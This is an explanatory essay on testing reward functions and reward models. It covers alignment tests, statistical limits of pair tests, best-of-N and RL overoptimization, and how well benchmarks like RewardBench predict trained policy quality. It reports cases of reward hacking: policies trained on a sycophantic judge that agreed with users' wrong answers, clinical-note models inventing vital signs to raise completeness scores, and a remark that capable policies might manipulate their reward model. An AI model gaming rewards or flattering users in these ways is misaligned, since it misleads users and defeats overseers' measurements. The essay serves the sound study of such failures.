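In each state, the test compares every action that is best under the human's reward with every action that isn't. It uses the feature totals that would follow from each action if the robot then behaved as the human wants. The robot passes if its weights give the better action a strictly higher weighted total in every comparison. The human's best policy is then also best under the robot's reward, and no inferior policy ties with it.

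In a pair test, a tie on a pair with a clear preference should count as a failure. Otherwise, a reward of 0 everywhere would pass. That reward makes every policy optimal, including the right one, so a robot with it might do anything.

Many of the inequalities are redundant, and a linear program can remove them. In a small grid world where reaching the goal adds 50 points, each ordinary cell subtracts 1 and each water cell subtracts 50, two trajectory pairs are enough. One checks that the robot prefers reaching the goal to wandering over more ordinary cells, and the other checks that it prefers crossing ordinary cells to crossing water.

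The guarantee rests on strong assumptions:

- The tester knows the human's reward, or has a good estimate of it.
- The robot always chooses an action that is optimal under its own reward.
- Both rewards are weighted sums of the same features.
- The robot will work in the environment for which the tester built the test.

Unless we assume that a robot chooses optimally, no finite number of observed actions can certify its policy exactly. A robot that picks at random between a right and a wrong action still gets ten questions right about once in 1,000 attempts.

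In a driving simulator, Brown and colleagues relaxed the requirement that the tester know the reward by estimating it from preferences. When those preferences were generated from a known reward, the best tests classified other rewards as aligned or misaligned with 100% accuracy, and one of those tests needed only six of the 100 pairs collected. In a pilot with real human preferences, accuracy fell to 72%.

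They also found a way around the limit to one environment, at least in theory. The tester builds two artificial environments in which the robot can either stay in a state or gamble between the best and worst states. These gambles resemble the choice between parking and a risky trip, and they show whether the robot values each state about as the human does. However, the tester must see the robot's whole policy in both environments, so these two tests involve a separate choice for every state.

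### Why neural reward models fall outside the theorem

The last layer of a neural reward model computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's final internal state. Brown and colleagues point out that the features in their theorem may come from a neural network in this way.

The geometry then still applies to the last layer, but the test may leave most of that layer unconstrained. If the internal state has 4,096 numbers, 500 pairs can test at most 500 independent combinations of the layer's weights. At least 3,596 other independent combinations could change by any amount without affecting any result.

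Testing more pairs wouldn't be enough to certify the reward model, because the theorem also requires the human to rank answers by a weighted sum of the model's internal features, and there is no reason to expect that. If the network represents a false answer and a true one almost identically, no choice of final weights can fix the problem. The tester also can't list every possible answer, whereas the grid-world test lists every state and action. Even the right reward wouldn't guarantee the behaviour of a language model trained on it, because the trained model isn't an optimal policy.

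### What 300 random pairs can show

Statistics can give a weaker guarantee without any assumption about features. If a reward ranks a share $e$ of pairs wrongly, the chance that it passes $n$ randomly drawn pairs is

$$(1-e)^n.$$

A reward with an error rate of 1% has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, chance of passing all 300 pairs. A reward that passes all 300 therefore has an error rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. After $n$ passes and no failures, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about $3/n$. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 pairs, and one in a million requires about 3 million. A single failure among 300 pairs raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

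The limit holds only for the source of the pairs. If the pairs came from one language model's answers to customer questions, the result doesn't cover medical questions or another model's answers.

The limit also requires the pairs to be independent. A tester can get 300 pairs from 25 trajectories by comparing each one with all the others, but these are far less informative than 300 pairs that share no trajectories. If 1% of trajectories exploit a loophole, there is a 78% chance (0.99²⁵) that none of the 25 does. Trying many rewards weakens the limit too. If ten rewards each get 1% of pairs wrong and their mistakes are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes all 300.

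Hand-picked pairs give no such limit, however many there are, because they aren't a random sample. They can still be better for testing a particular weight. If one drive in 10,000 ends in a crash, 300 random pairs have only about a 6% chance of including a crash. The hand-picked pair with a 1% risk rules out every $c$ below 995 by itself. A careful test uses random pairs to estimate the error rate and hand-picked pairs to check rare but important outcomes.

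### Twelve trajectories compared with 1,200

Muslimani and colleagues measured how well a small set of trajectories can substitute for a large one. They used the food-and-water grid and 54 reward functions, most of them written by people or adapted from human-written ones. They computed each function's Trajectory Alignment Coefficient on 1,200 trajectories and again on smaller sets, then checked whether the order of the functions by coefficient stayed the same. They drew 50 sets of each size.

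| Trajectories in the small set | Average rank correlation with the 1,200 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.795 | 0.131 |
| 12 | 0.828 | 0.105 |
| 25 | 0.930 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 0.979 | 0.009 |
| 500 | 0.992 | 0.005 |

A correlation of 0.828 means that, ties aside, the small set ordered about 91% of pairs of reward functions the same way as the large one. That is good agreement for so few comparisons, since 12 trajectories make only 66 pairs of trajectories and 1,200 make 719,400. The result depended partly on which trajectories were drawn, though, and increasing the set to 25 cut the variation by about two thirds.

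The choice of trajectories probably helped, because they came from partly trained agents, with equal numbers from low, medium and high levels of success. Muslimani and colleagues warn that trajectories from only one region of a task can miss faults elsewhere. As in their user study, the ranking contained no human errors.

The experiment supports using a small, varied set to compare rewards, but it doesn't show that 12 trajectories are enough to reveal a rare loophole. Both sets came from the same kinds of agents, so if none of those agents used a loophole, it wouldn't appear in the set of 1,200 either. The grid also has only 64 states, while a driving task has far more states in which the reward could be wrong.

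### How selection finds rare mistakes

A low error rate would be reassuring if the policy went on producing the same outcomes as in the test. Best-of-N sampling changes this by keeping only the answer with the highest score. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but gets a higher score than any good answer. Best-of-N returns it whenever it appears in the batch, which happens with probability

$$1 - 0.999^N.$$

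| Answers in the batch | Chance of returning the bad answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

The same reward model would usually pass a test on random pairs. It misranks any pair that contains one of these answers, but only about 0.2% of pairs do, well below the 1% limit. A set of 300 pairs has 600 answers, and there is a 55% chance that all 600 are ordinary. A tester could therefore see a perfect result and then get a bad answer from most batches of 1,000.

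Training has a similar effect. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) describe a case where good answers are worth 0 and bad ones −1, but the reward model gives the bad ones a positive score. If that score is +1 and the starting model writes a bad answer once in 1,000 times, the reward model's average squared error is 0.001 × 2² = 0.004, which looks excellent.

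With the usual KL penalty, ideal training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the optimisation, so a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Bad answers make up 5% of the trained model's output at $\beta = 4$, 52% at $\beta = 7$ and 96% at $\beta = 10$. The reward model and its average error are the same in all three cases.

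### When low error does limit the damage

Brown and colleagues prove that if a reward is nearly right in every state, a policy that is optimal for it is nearly optimal for the true reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of at most 0.05 per step can change a policy's return by at most 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5 points. The reward might underrate the best policy by 5 points and overrate another by 5, so a policy that is optimal for it can fall at most 10 points short of the best true return. But this bound requires a limit on the largest error in any state, and a sample of pairs gives only an average.

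How useful an average is depends on coverage, meaning how often the test data include the outcomes that a good or trained policy would produce. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measure the reward model's average squared error $\varepsilon^2$ on the starting model's own answers, then compare any method of choosing answers with a better policy. Their coverage number $C$ is 1 if the better policy is the same as the starting model, and 1,600 if that policy always gives an answer that the starting model gives once in 1,600 times.

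They prove that for any method, and for any $C$ from 16 up to the largest possible value, there are cases in which the method loses at least

$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

in true reward compared with the better policy. With a typical error of 0.01, the loss is 0.01 when $C$ is 16 and 0.1 when $C$ is 1,600. Most reward models with that error needn't do so badly. But a tester who knows only the average error can't rule it out, and no cleverer way of using the scores removes the problem.

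In best-of-N, drawing more answers makes it more likely that the batch contains a good one, but Huang and colleagues show that the possible loss from the reward model's mistakes also grows, roughly as $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$. With the same typical error of 0.01, that expression equals 0.04 for 16 answers and 0.32 for 1,000. In some cases the loss does grow at this rate, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. The best batch size depends on the error and the coverage for each prompt, which developers generally don't know.

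Dandapanthula and colleagues give a result in the more hopeful direction. Let $r$ be the tested reward, $h$ the true one, and let the tester draw outputs from some chosen source. For ideal training with a KL penalty, the loss is at most

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \times K \times \operatorname{Var}(h - r).$$

The loss counts the KL penalty as well as the true reward. The variance measures how much the reward's error differs between outputs from the tester's source, so adding 10 points to every score does not change it. The coverage factor $K$ compares that source with the policies that training could produce from $r$, $h$, or any mixture of the two. It is the largest ratio of an output's probability under any of these policies to its probability under the source.

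With $\beta = 4$, a variance of 0.01 and $K = 2$, meaning that no output is more than twice as common after training as in the test, the loss is at most 0.04. If some output is 1,000 times as common, $K$ rises to 1,000 and the limit to 20, which is useless for rewards between 0 and 1. The test therefore rules out a poor policy only if the outputs that training will favour appear in it often enough.

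Passing a test on ranked pairs doesn't directly tell us the variance of the error in the scores either. That variance is half the average squared error in the score gap between two random outputs, so it depends on the size of the gaps, which a pair test doesn't measure.

### Testing the outputs that training will favour

These results suggest drawing test outputs from a policy already trained on the reward, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do when they repair hand-written rewards. Dandapanthula and colleagues developed envelope sampling, a version for language models. It starts with the outputs of a model optimised for the current reward and increases the share of the rarer ones. Experts then label a sample, and the developer corrects the reward before the final training run.

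In one experiment, a language model answered trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer. A copy of the same model, prompted to reward agreement with the user, judged the answers. Optimising for the judge raised the answering model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. The researchers then replaced the judge's scores with correct ones on a labelled sample. The error rate was still above 33% after 256 labels on typical answers, but it was 2.1% after 256 labels from envelope sampling.

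The difference arose because typical answers were right 97% of the time, so the labelled samples seldom included the mistakes that the judge overrated. Labelling every possible answer to the questions at least once took about 450 draws with envelope sampling and more than 14,000 when sampling typical answers.

The other experiment was closer to ordinary use. A model wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations, and a judge scored how complete the notes were. The judge gave credit for vital signs, such as blood pressure, even when the model had invented them. Another model used eight labelled notes to rewrite the judge's instructions.

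| | Before training | After training, typical notes labelled | After training, envelope notes labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Quality according to a stronger model | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |

Eight typical notes have only about a 12% chance of including one with three or more invented vital signs, so it isn't surprising that labelling them missed the problem. The quality scores came from a language model standing in for doctors, so the count of invented vital signs is more convincing. Envelope sampling also assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the judge's, and Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that developers typically can't verify this.

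Covering everything that training might favour takes a lot of data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains how a pessimistic method can manage with less. Suppose one option has an estimated value of 0.7, give or take 0.1, and another has 0.9, give or take 0.6. A greedy method picks the second. A pessimistic method compares the lower ends of the ranges, 0.6 and 0.3, and picks the first. It can do about as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data contain little information about other policies.

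The same contrast appears with rewards learned from comparisons. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) constructs a problem with four actions in which the greedy choice stays at least 0.1 below the best on average, for any number of comparisons above one. The pessimistic choice gets closer to the best as comparisons are added. What a passed test rules out therefore depends partly on how cautiously the developer uses the reward.

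### Rewards that failed to train a second agent

A reward learned from pairs with poor coverage can fail when it is used to train a new agent. Researchers often learned a reward and trained an agent at the same time, asking for preferences between clips of the agent's latest behaviour. They took good performance by that agent as a sign that the reward was good. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze such rewards and used them to train new agents from scratch. The new agents often did much worse under the true reward.

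In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, training the original agent for longer made it run better but made the learned reward worse for training new agents. McKinney and colleagues compared training budgets of up to 8 million steps and trained 50 new agents for each. With the largest budget, nearly all the clips showed good running, while with 1 million steps they covered a much wider range of behaviour. The researchers suggest that the reward had learned to distinguish good running from slightly better running, and gave poor guidance to a new agent that could hardly move.

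A test on pairs from the original agent would probably have missed this, because those pairs have the same gap as the training data. Pairs that each set a clumsy run against a very clumsy one might have revealed it.

The cause was easier to see in a grid with two rooms, where the true reward came from staying in the inner room. The original agent seldom left that room, so the preferences contained almost no information about the outer one, and some learned rewards happened to be very high there. New agents trained on a single learned reward sometimes pursued those high values and earned almost no true reward. When the researchers averaged five separately trained rewards, the accidental high values shrank and every new agent did at least as well as the original. The experiments used simulated preferences and simple tasks, so they don't show that averaging would protect a large language model.

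## Whether test scores predict the quality of trained policies

The mathematical limits on what a passed test can guarantee describe worst cases, so a higher score may still predict better results in practice. To measure how well it does, researchers score several reward models on ranked pairs and use each model to choose answers or train a policy. They then calculate the correlation between the test scores and the quality of the results.

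The correlation between test scores and policy quality depends heavily on which reward models researchers include. Suppose it is 0.87 across a varied group. Among reward models whose scores are a quarter as spread out, the same relationship would give a correlation of about 0.40, because the models differ less while the random scatter in the results stays the same. Adding a few very bad reward models widens the spread and raises the correlation.

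The researchers also need to measure the quality of the trained policy. Asking people to judge it is expensive, so most studies use a substitute, such as another reward model, a set of automatically graded tests or a language-model judge.

It also matters whether the reward is used for best-of-N sampling or training, because only training can make the language model's answers quite unlike those in the test.

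### How optimisation can make answers worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimising a policy more and more strongly against an imperfect reward. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised a language model against each of them and tracked the ground-truth score. Over-optimisation occurred when the small reward model's score kept rising but the ground-truth score, after rising at first, began to fall.

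They express the amount of optimisation as a distance $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-N sampling, the divergence depends only on the number of answers:

$$d^2 = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The ground-truth reward, measured from the starting policy's average, then follows a simple curve:

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward model's errors later reduce it. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the reward is 0.90 at 16 answers, peaks at 1.00 at about 148, and falls to 0.66 at 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results with up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula is $d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$.

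Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they could withstand more optimisation. More training data generally helped too, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues also compared each reward model's loss on held-out pairs with the quality of the answers it chose from 1,000 candidates. They found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss withstand optimisation equally well, even if one is larger and the other had more training data.

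### What accuracy would predict if errors were random

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Its mildest form, regressional Goodhart, requires nothing worse than random error. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both are normally distributed around 0. Among answers with score $s$, the average true quality is

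$$s \times \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

If quality and noise vary equally, an answer that scores 4 points above average is expected to be only 2 points better than average. The other 2 points are noise, so choosing the highest-scoring answer partly selects for noise.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, connect this fraction to ranking accuracy. They express the relationship as an integral and solve it numerically, but it simplifies to

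$$\text{real share of the gain} = \sin^2\!\bigl(\pi(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\bigr),$$

where $a$ is the accuracy on random pairs. A reward model with 60% accuracy delivers about 10% of the improvement that its scores suggest. At 75% accuracy the share is half, and at 90% it is about 90%.

Not all errors can be like this. If they were, a more accurate reward model would always be better, and optimisation would never make answers worse as long as accuracy was above 50%, but Gao and colleagues saw the ground-truth score fall. They mainly blame extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes answers outside the range that the reward model learned from. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model keeps giving them higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps. Accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor measure of such errors.

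Gao and colleagues add that a more capable policy might actively manipulate its reward model. They thought their own models were too weak to do this, and they advise caution in extrapolating from their curves.

### The first direct comparisons

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same language model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They used each model in turn as the ground truth for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they compared a policy optimised for the imperfect reward with one optimised for the ground truth. If the starting policy has a ground-truth score of 1, the policy optimised for the imperfect reward scores 2 and the one optimised for the ground truth scores 3, then optimising for the imperfect reward achieved half of the possible gain.

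Accuracy on the first RewardBench correlated with this share at 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.64 for PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning method that repeatedly scores new answers from the policy). Wen and colleagues call the link weak because reward models with similar accuracy often led to policies of quite different quality. When one reward model served as the ground truth, its score hardly fell as optimisation against the others increased, but when another served as the ground truth, the score fell for nearly all of them.

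Even these correlations may overstate how well test scores predict policy quality. The ten reward models differed mainly in how much random noise their labels contained, whereas public reward models also have different biases. The 90 combinations also reuse the same ten models, so they contain much less information than 90 separate experiments would.

The same study tested whether better-chosen pairs would predict more. Taking the test answers from the language model to be optimised didn't reliably help. The quality of the answers mattered more:

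- For best-of-N, the most informative pairs set a middling answer against a poor one.
- For PPO, they set a very good answer against a middling one. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO moves the policy further, so the reward model has to judge better answers.

Collecting five answers per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. When the total number of comparisons was fixed, the extra answers gave no clear benefit for PPO. Calibration error predicted policy quality poorly, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06.

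Matching the subject of the test pairs to the subject of the prompts improved predictions only for best-of-N selection. There, accuracy on maths pairs had a rank correlation of 0.61 with results on maths prompts, and accuracy on other subjects predicted those results much less well. For PPO, the maths correlation was only 0.15, and accuracy on safety pairs predicted the maths results better. Wen and colleagues think different kinds of prompts influence each other during training.

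Unusually, Frick and colleagues had people judge the final policies. They used nine leading reward models to score 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model and prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the preferred one and another became the rejected one. They then trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of pairs and doesn't use the reward model to score the policy's new answers. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the policies without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes in six days.

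Of the 12 metrics examined, accuracy on single human votes was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77 with the final ranking. Giving more weight to the subjects in which each reward model did worst raised the correlation to 0.80, which suggests that a weakness in one subject can make the whole policy worse. How well a reward model ranked 20 existing language models had almost no correlation with the results.

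With only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.77 is wide, running from about 0.2 to 0.95. The figure is also probably inflated by chance, since it was the best result among many metrics. In addition, the test closely resembled the outcome, because both used votes from the same website.

Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes. Frick and colleagues had chosen reward models for doing well on that benchmark, so the scores covered a narrow range. The policies were also close in quality: the best would beat the worst in only about 56% of votes. Four of the nine scored slightly below the untrained Llama model, though within the margin of error.

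### Choosing among a fixed model's answers

*RewardBench 2* reports the strongest positive result. It used Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model that Ai2 had trained on example answers but not yet on preferences, to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven public tests. The tests covered maths, coding, factual questions, reasoning, instruction following and general chat. Each of 113 reward models then chose the answer it rated best for each prompt. The correlation between the reward models' benchmark scores and the average results of their chosen answers was 0.87.

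This figure is much more certain than those from 2024 because it comes from 113 reward models. If those models were independent, the margin of error would span about 0.82 to 0.91. The Factuality domain predicted the average best, and the Math domain predicted results in both maths and coding well. Focus and Ties were less predictive, probably because none of the seven tests measures those skills directly.

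Two design choices favour a high correlation. The reward models ranged from very poor to very good, and the developers deliberately chose a weak language model. They had tried stronger ones, but those got so many of the 16 answers right that a good reward model could do little better than random selection. If 15 of the 16 answers are right, random selection succeeds 94% of the time. The choice of reward model will therefore probably matter less when a developer is trying to improve a strong model on tasks it already does well.

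Accuracy is a suitable test of reward models for best-of-N in one respect, because both depend only on the order of the scores. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is optimal if we measure a reward model's error by its rankings rather than its exact scores.

Accuracy averages over all pairs, while best-of-N selection uses only the top of the ranking. With 64 answers, half of the selected answers come from about the top 1% of scores. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether faults at the top of the ranking go unnoticed. It examines 65 combinations of task and reward model, using the pools of 32 answers per prompt that Frick and colleagues had published.

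Cases where the best-scoring answers were unusually bad were rare, and all of them were in coding. Frick and colleagues had also seen many reward models over-optimise on coding problems. Gui and colleagues devised a measure based only on the top of the ranking. It reliably predicted where a limit on $N$ would improve the results, but ordinary ranking accuracy predicted this about as well. So for batches of up to 32 answers, accuracy misses less than the theory might suggest, though these results can't show what would happen with thousands of answers.

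### When training changes the model

RewardBench 2 also reports on policies trained with PPO, using 17 reward models and the same Tulu starting model. It measures their quality as the average score on nine automatically marked tests. The starting model averaged 54.1, and a version that Ai2 had trained with DPO averaged 60.3.

Nine of the reward models came from the Tulu family and were trained on preferences for the same kind of prompts that PPO used. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The best policy came from a reward model with a benchmark score of 55.6, the second-lowest of the nine.

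The other surprise came from reward models that didn't match the policy. Some started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model. Others started from Tulu but learned only from Skywork's preference data, which has different prompts from those in the PPO training. The reward models in this table had the same training settings:

| Reward model built on | Preference data | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
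|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

The reward models built on Llama Instruct have higher benchmark scores and choose better answers than those in the other family, but the policies trained with them are worse. One of them had the highest benchmark score of all 17 reward models, yet it improved the policy by just 0.4 points. Both families descend from the same Llama base model and differ only in their later training. A weaker KL penalty did not close the gap in policy quality.

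The choice of reward models has an enormous effect on the correlation here. The published scores give these figures:

| Reward models included | Number | Correlation with best-of-16 | Correlation with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| All except the worst | 16 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| Only those that match the policy | 12 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Matching, with scores of at least 49.8 | 9 | 0.72 | −0.26 |
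| All with scores of at least 49.8 | 14 | 0.66 | −0.72 |

The last row leaves out only the three reward models trained on reversed preferences, which nobody would use. This cuts the spread of benchmark scores by nearly two thirds. The narrower range alone would lower the best-of-16 correlation from 0.92 to about 0.64, which is almost exactly the observed value. It would lower the PPO correlation from 0.72 to about 0.35, but the observed value is −0.72, so the narrower range can't explain the reversal. Among the 14 usable reward models, those that don't match the policy score highest, so a developer who picked the highest-scoring one would get the worst policy.

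The five mismatched reward models all come from one experiment with one starting policy, so the size of the penalty may differ elsewhere. Reward models from different families might do even worse, but the developers left them out because using a reward model that splits text into different tokens is complicated. They also report each policy's best checkpoint across several training settings, which hides any decline later in training. Teams that can't measure quality as thoroughly would find it harder to stop training at the right moment.

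*RewardBench 2* recommends that developers use the leading reward model's data and training settings to train a model from the same family as the policy, rather than use the leading model itself.

In other training experiments, too, benchmark scores only loosely predicted the quality of the trained policy. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes how one team trained its reasoning models, reports that a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily lead to better results on ArenaHard, a test of general chat. A 7-billion-parameter reward model improved the policy's results partly by making answers longer, while a 72-billion-parameter model kept their length much steadier.

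*R-Align* (2026) found correlations of only 0.37, 0.38 and 0.22 between the accuracy of generative reward models on three benchmarks and the quality of the policies trained with them. On one benchmark, all the accuracies were between 73% and 76%. Such a narrow range would make almost any correlation look weak, but scores that also took into account the reward models' written reasons had a correlation of 0.95 with policy quality on the same benchmark.

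### Tests built for the task

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports a contrary result and introduces CARE, a benchmark of cultural knowledge. The study also used 17 reward models and started from the same Tulu model. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of the first RewardBench, explained less than 10% of the variation in the trained policies' results, while accuracy on CARE explained more than 60% (a correlation above 0.77).

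These reward models came from various base models, so a test can predict training results even when some reward models don't match the policy. However, the training used a different method, group relative policy optimisation, which scores several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average. The same researchers designed the benchmark and the comparison, and CARE might predict results on other tasks no better than M-RewardBench did on theirs.

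Ma and colleagues make a similar claim for their benchmark of personal preferences, and describe its scores as strongly correlated with the quality of the resulting policies. They applied six reward models to a very small language model with 0.5 billion parameters. A larger language model then judged whether each answer covered the points that the user wanted. These are the averages over their three subject areas:

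| Reward model | Accuracy | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 0.189 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The rank correlation with accuracy is 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. These correlations are higher than those for two earlier sets of personal preferences, which were between 0.03 and 0.14, but they aren't strong. Six reward models in a random order would give a correlation of at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time and at least 0.26 about a third of the time. Ma and colleagues point out that they measured each accuracy on hundreds of pairs. This makes the accuracies reliable, but it doesn't make up for having only six reward models.

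Excluding one reward model, InternLM2 1.8B, raises the PPO correlation from 0.37 to 0.90. The training was also erratic. It used no KL penalty, and two of the six policies scored below the untrained model's average of 0.136. The policy trained with Skywork V2 8B scored 0.361 on lifestyle questions but only 0.022 on society questions. Repeating each training run a few times would show how much of the ranking is due to chance.

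### Whether accuracy is necessary, and whether it is enough

*RewardBench 2* concludes that a good accuracy score is a prerequisite for successful RLHF but is not sufficient.

There is strong evidence that high accuracy is not sufficient for a good policy. The most accurate of the 17 reward models hardly improved its policy, and Wen and colleagues found that reward models with similar accuracy produced policies of very different quality. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, selecting answers with a reward that had a ranking accuracy of 83% still gave worse answers as $N$ grew, because the reward's errors were largest on bad answers. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes versions of accuracy that account for how much harm each mistake does in training. These usually predict results better, but sometimes still poorly.

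Whether accuracy is necessary is harder to settle. Among the reward models that matched the policy in the RewardBench 2 experiment, the three with the lowest scores did train the three worst policies:

| Benchmark score | PPO result | Change from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 42.0 | 56.4 | +2.3 |
| 21.9 | 54.2 | +0.1 |
| 6.1 | 38.0 | −16.1 |

The reward model that scored 21.9 did about as well as random guessing and left the policy almost unchanged. The one that scored 6.1 usually preferred the wrong answer and seriously damaged the policy. These results are good evidence that a reward model has to beat chance by some margin, but they don't show that it needs a high score, because the benefit levelled off somewhere between 42.0 and 49.8.

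High pairwise accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for selecting the best answer. Suppose four answers rank A, B, C, D from best to worst. A reward that ranks them A, D, C, B gets three of the six pairs right but still selects the best answer. A reward that ranks them B, A, C, D gets five pairs right but selects B instead of A.

InternLM2 1.8B may be a real example. It had by far the lowest accuracy of Ma and colleagues' six reward models, only a little above chance, yet it came second in both best-of-16 and PPO, and nearly tied for first in PPO. One result from such unstable training is weak evidence, but the best-of-16 result involved no training and agrees with it. A less surprising explanation is that Gemini-3-Flash, which wrote the benchmark's answers, is far stronger than the policy, and a reward model could be better at comparing the policy's clumsy answers than the benchmark's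 polished ones.

Another gap in the RewardBench 2 results is that the three weak reward models in the table are the ones with reversed preferences. A more useful test of necessity would include reward models that are weak for ordinary reasons, such as too little data or a strong bias towards long answers, since a developer might use those by mistake.

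## Why accurate reward models can still train poor policies

The most accurate of the 17 reward models in the RewardBench 2 training experiment hardly improved its policy, perhaps because the reward model and policy came from different model families. Training can also depend on how far apart the scores are, how much damage each mistake does, and why the reward prefers one answer to another, but ranking accuracy doesn't depend on any of these.

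### Scores that are too close together

Pair tests ignore the size of the gap between two scores, but it matters in training, because the policy learns by comparing the scores of its own answers. In a simplified policy, each possible answer $y$ has its own adjustable number, its logit, and a higher logit makes the answer more likely. Training changes the logit at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - \bar r\bigr),$$

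where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy writes the answer, $r(y)$ is the answer's reward and $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. The logits of answers with above-average scores rise, and those of common answers change faster than those of rare ones.

Suppose a policy answers a question well 10% of the time, passably 40% of the time and badly 50% of the time. Here are two rewards that both use a scale from 0 to 1:

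| | Accurate reward | Inaccurate reward |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.52 | 1 |
| Passable answer | 0.51 | 0 |
| Bad answer | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Policy's average reward | 0.506 | 0.15 |
| Rate for the good answer | 0.1 × 0.014 = 0.0014 | 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.085 |

The rest of the accurate reward's scale covers gibberish and brilliant answers, neither of which this policy writes. The inaccurate reward scores the bad answer above the passable one, but training on it raises the good answer's logit about 60 times as fast.

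Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this effect in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* through reward variance, the variance of the reward across a policy's answers to a prompt. They prove that training is slow when this variance is low, however accurate the reward is. If $V$ is the average reward variance for the starting policy, the time needed to raise the ground-truth reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$. Cutting $V$ to a thousandth of its value therefore multiplies this lower bound by ten.

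"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?" proves that, for a simplified policy with one logit per answer and any starting point, some perfectly accurate reward trains the policy arbitrarily slowly, while some almost completely inaccurate reward trains it fast. The fast reward scores one good answer far above the rest and can rank all the others backwards. With 1,000 possible answers, it may order only 0.2% of pairs correctly. Fast and slow rewards exist at almost every level of accuracy, but accuracy is still useful because accurate rewards are usually harder for a policy to exploit.

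The same reward can also have high variance for one policy and low variance for another. For example, two rewards might each give a high score to a different good answer and the same low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes writes the first answer and never writes the second can learn from the first reward, but the second reward gives all its answers the same score. Similarly, the Lunar Lander reward that gave points only for a safe landing gives the same score to every attempt by a lander that always crashes.

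### Experiments on reward variance

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using the public reward model ArmoRM as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from the public dataset UltraFeedback. They made a sixth by squeezing the ground-truth scores together without changing their order. They put all the rewards on the same scale before comparing them.

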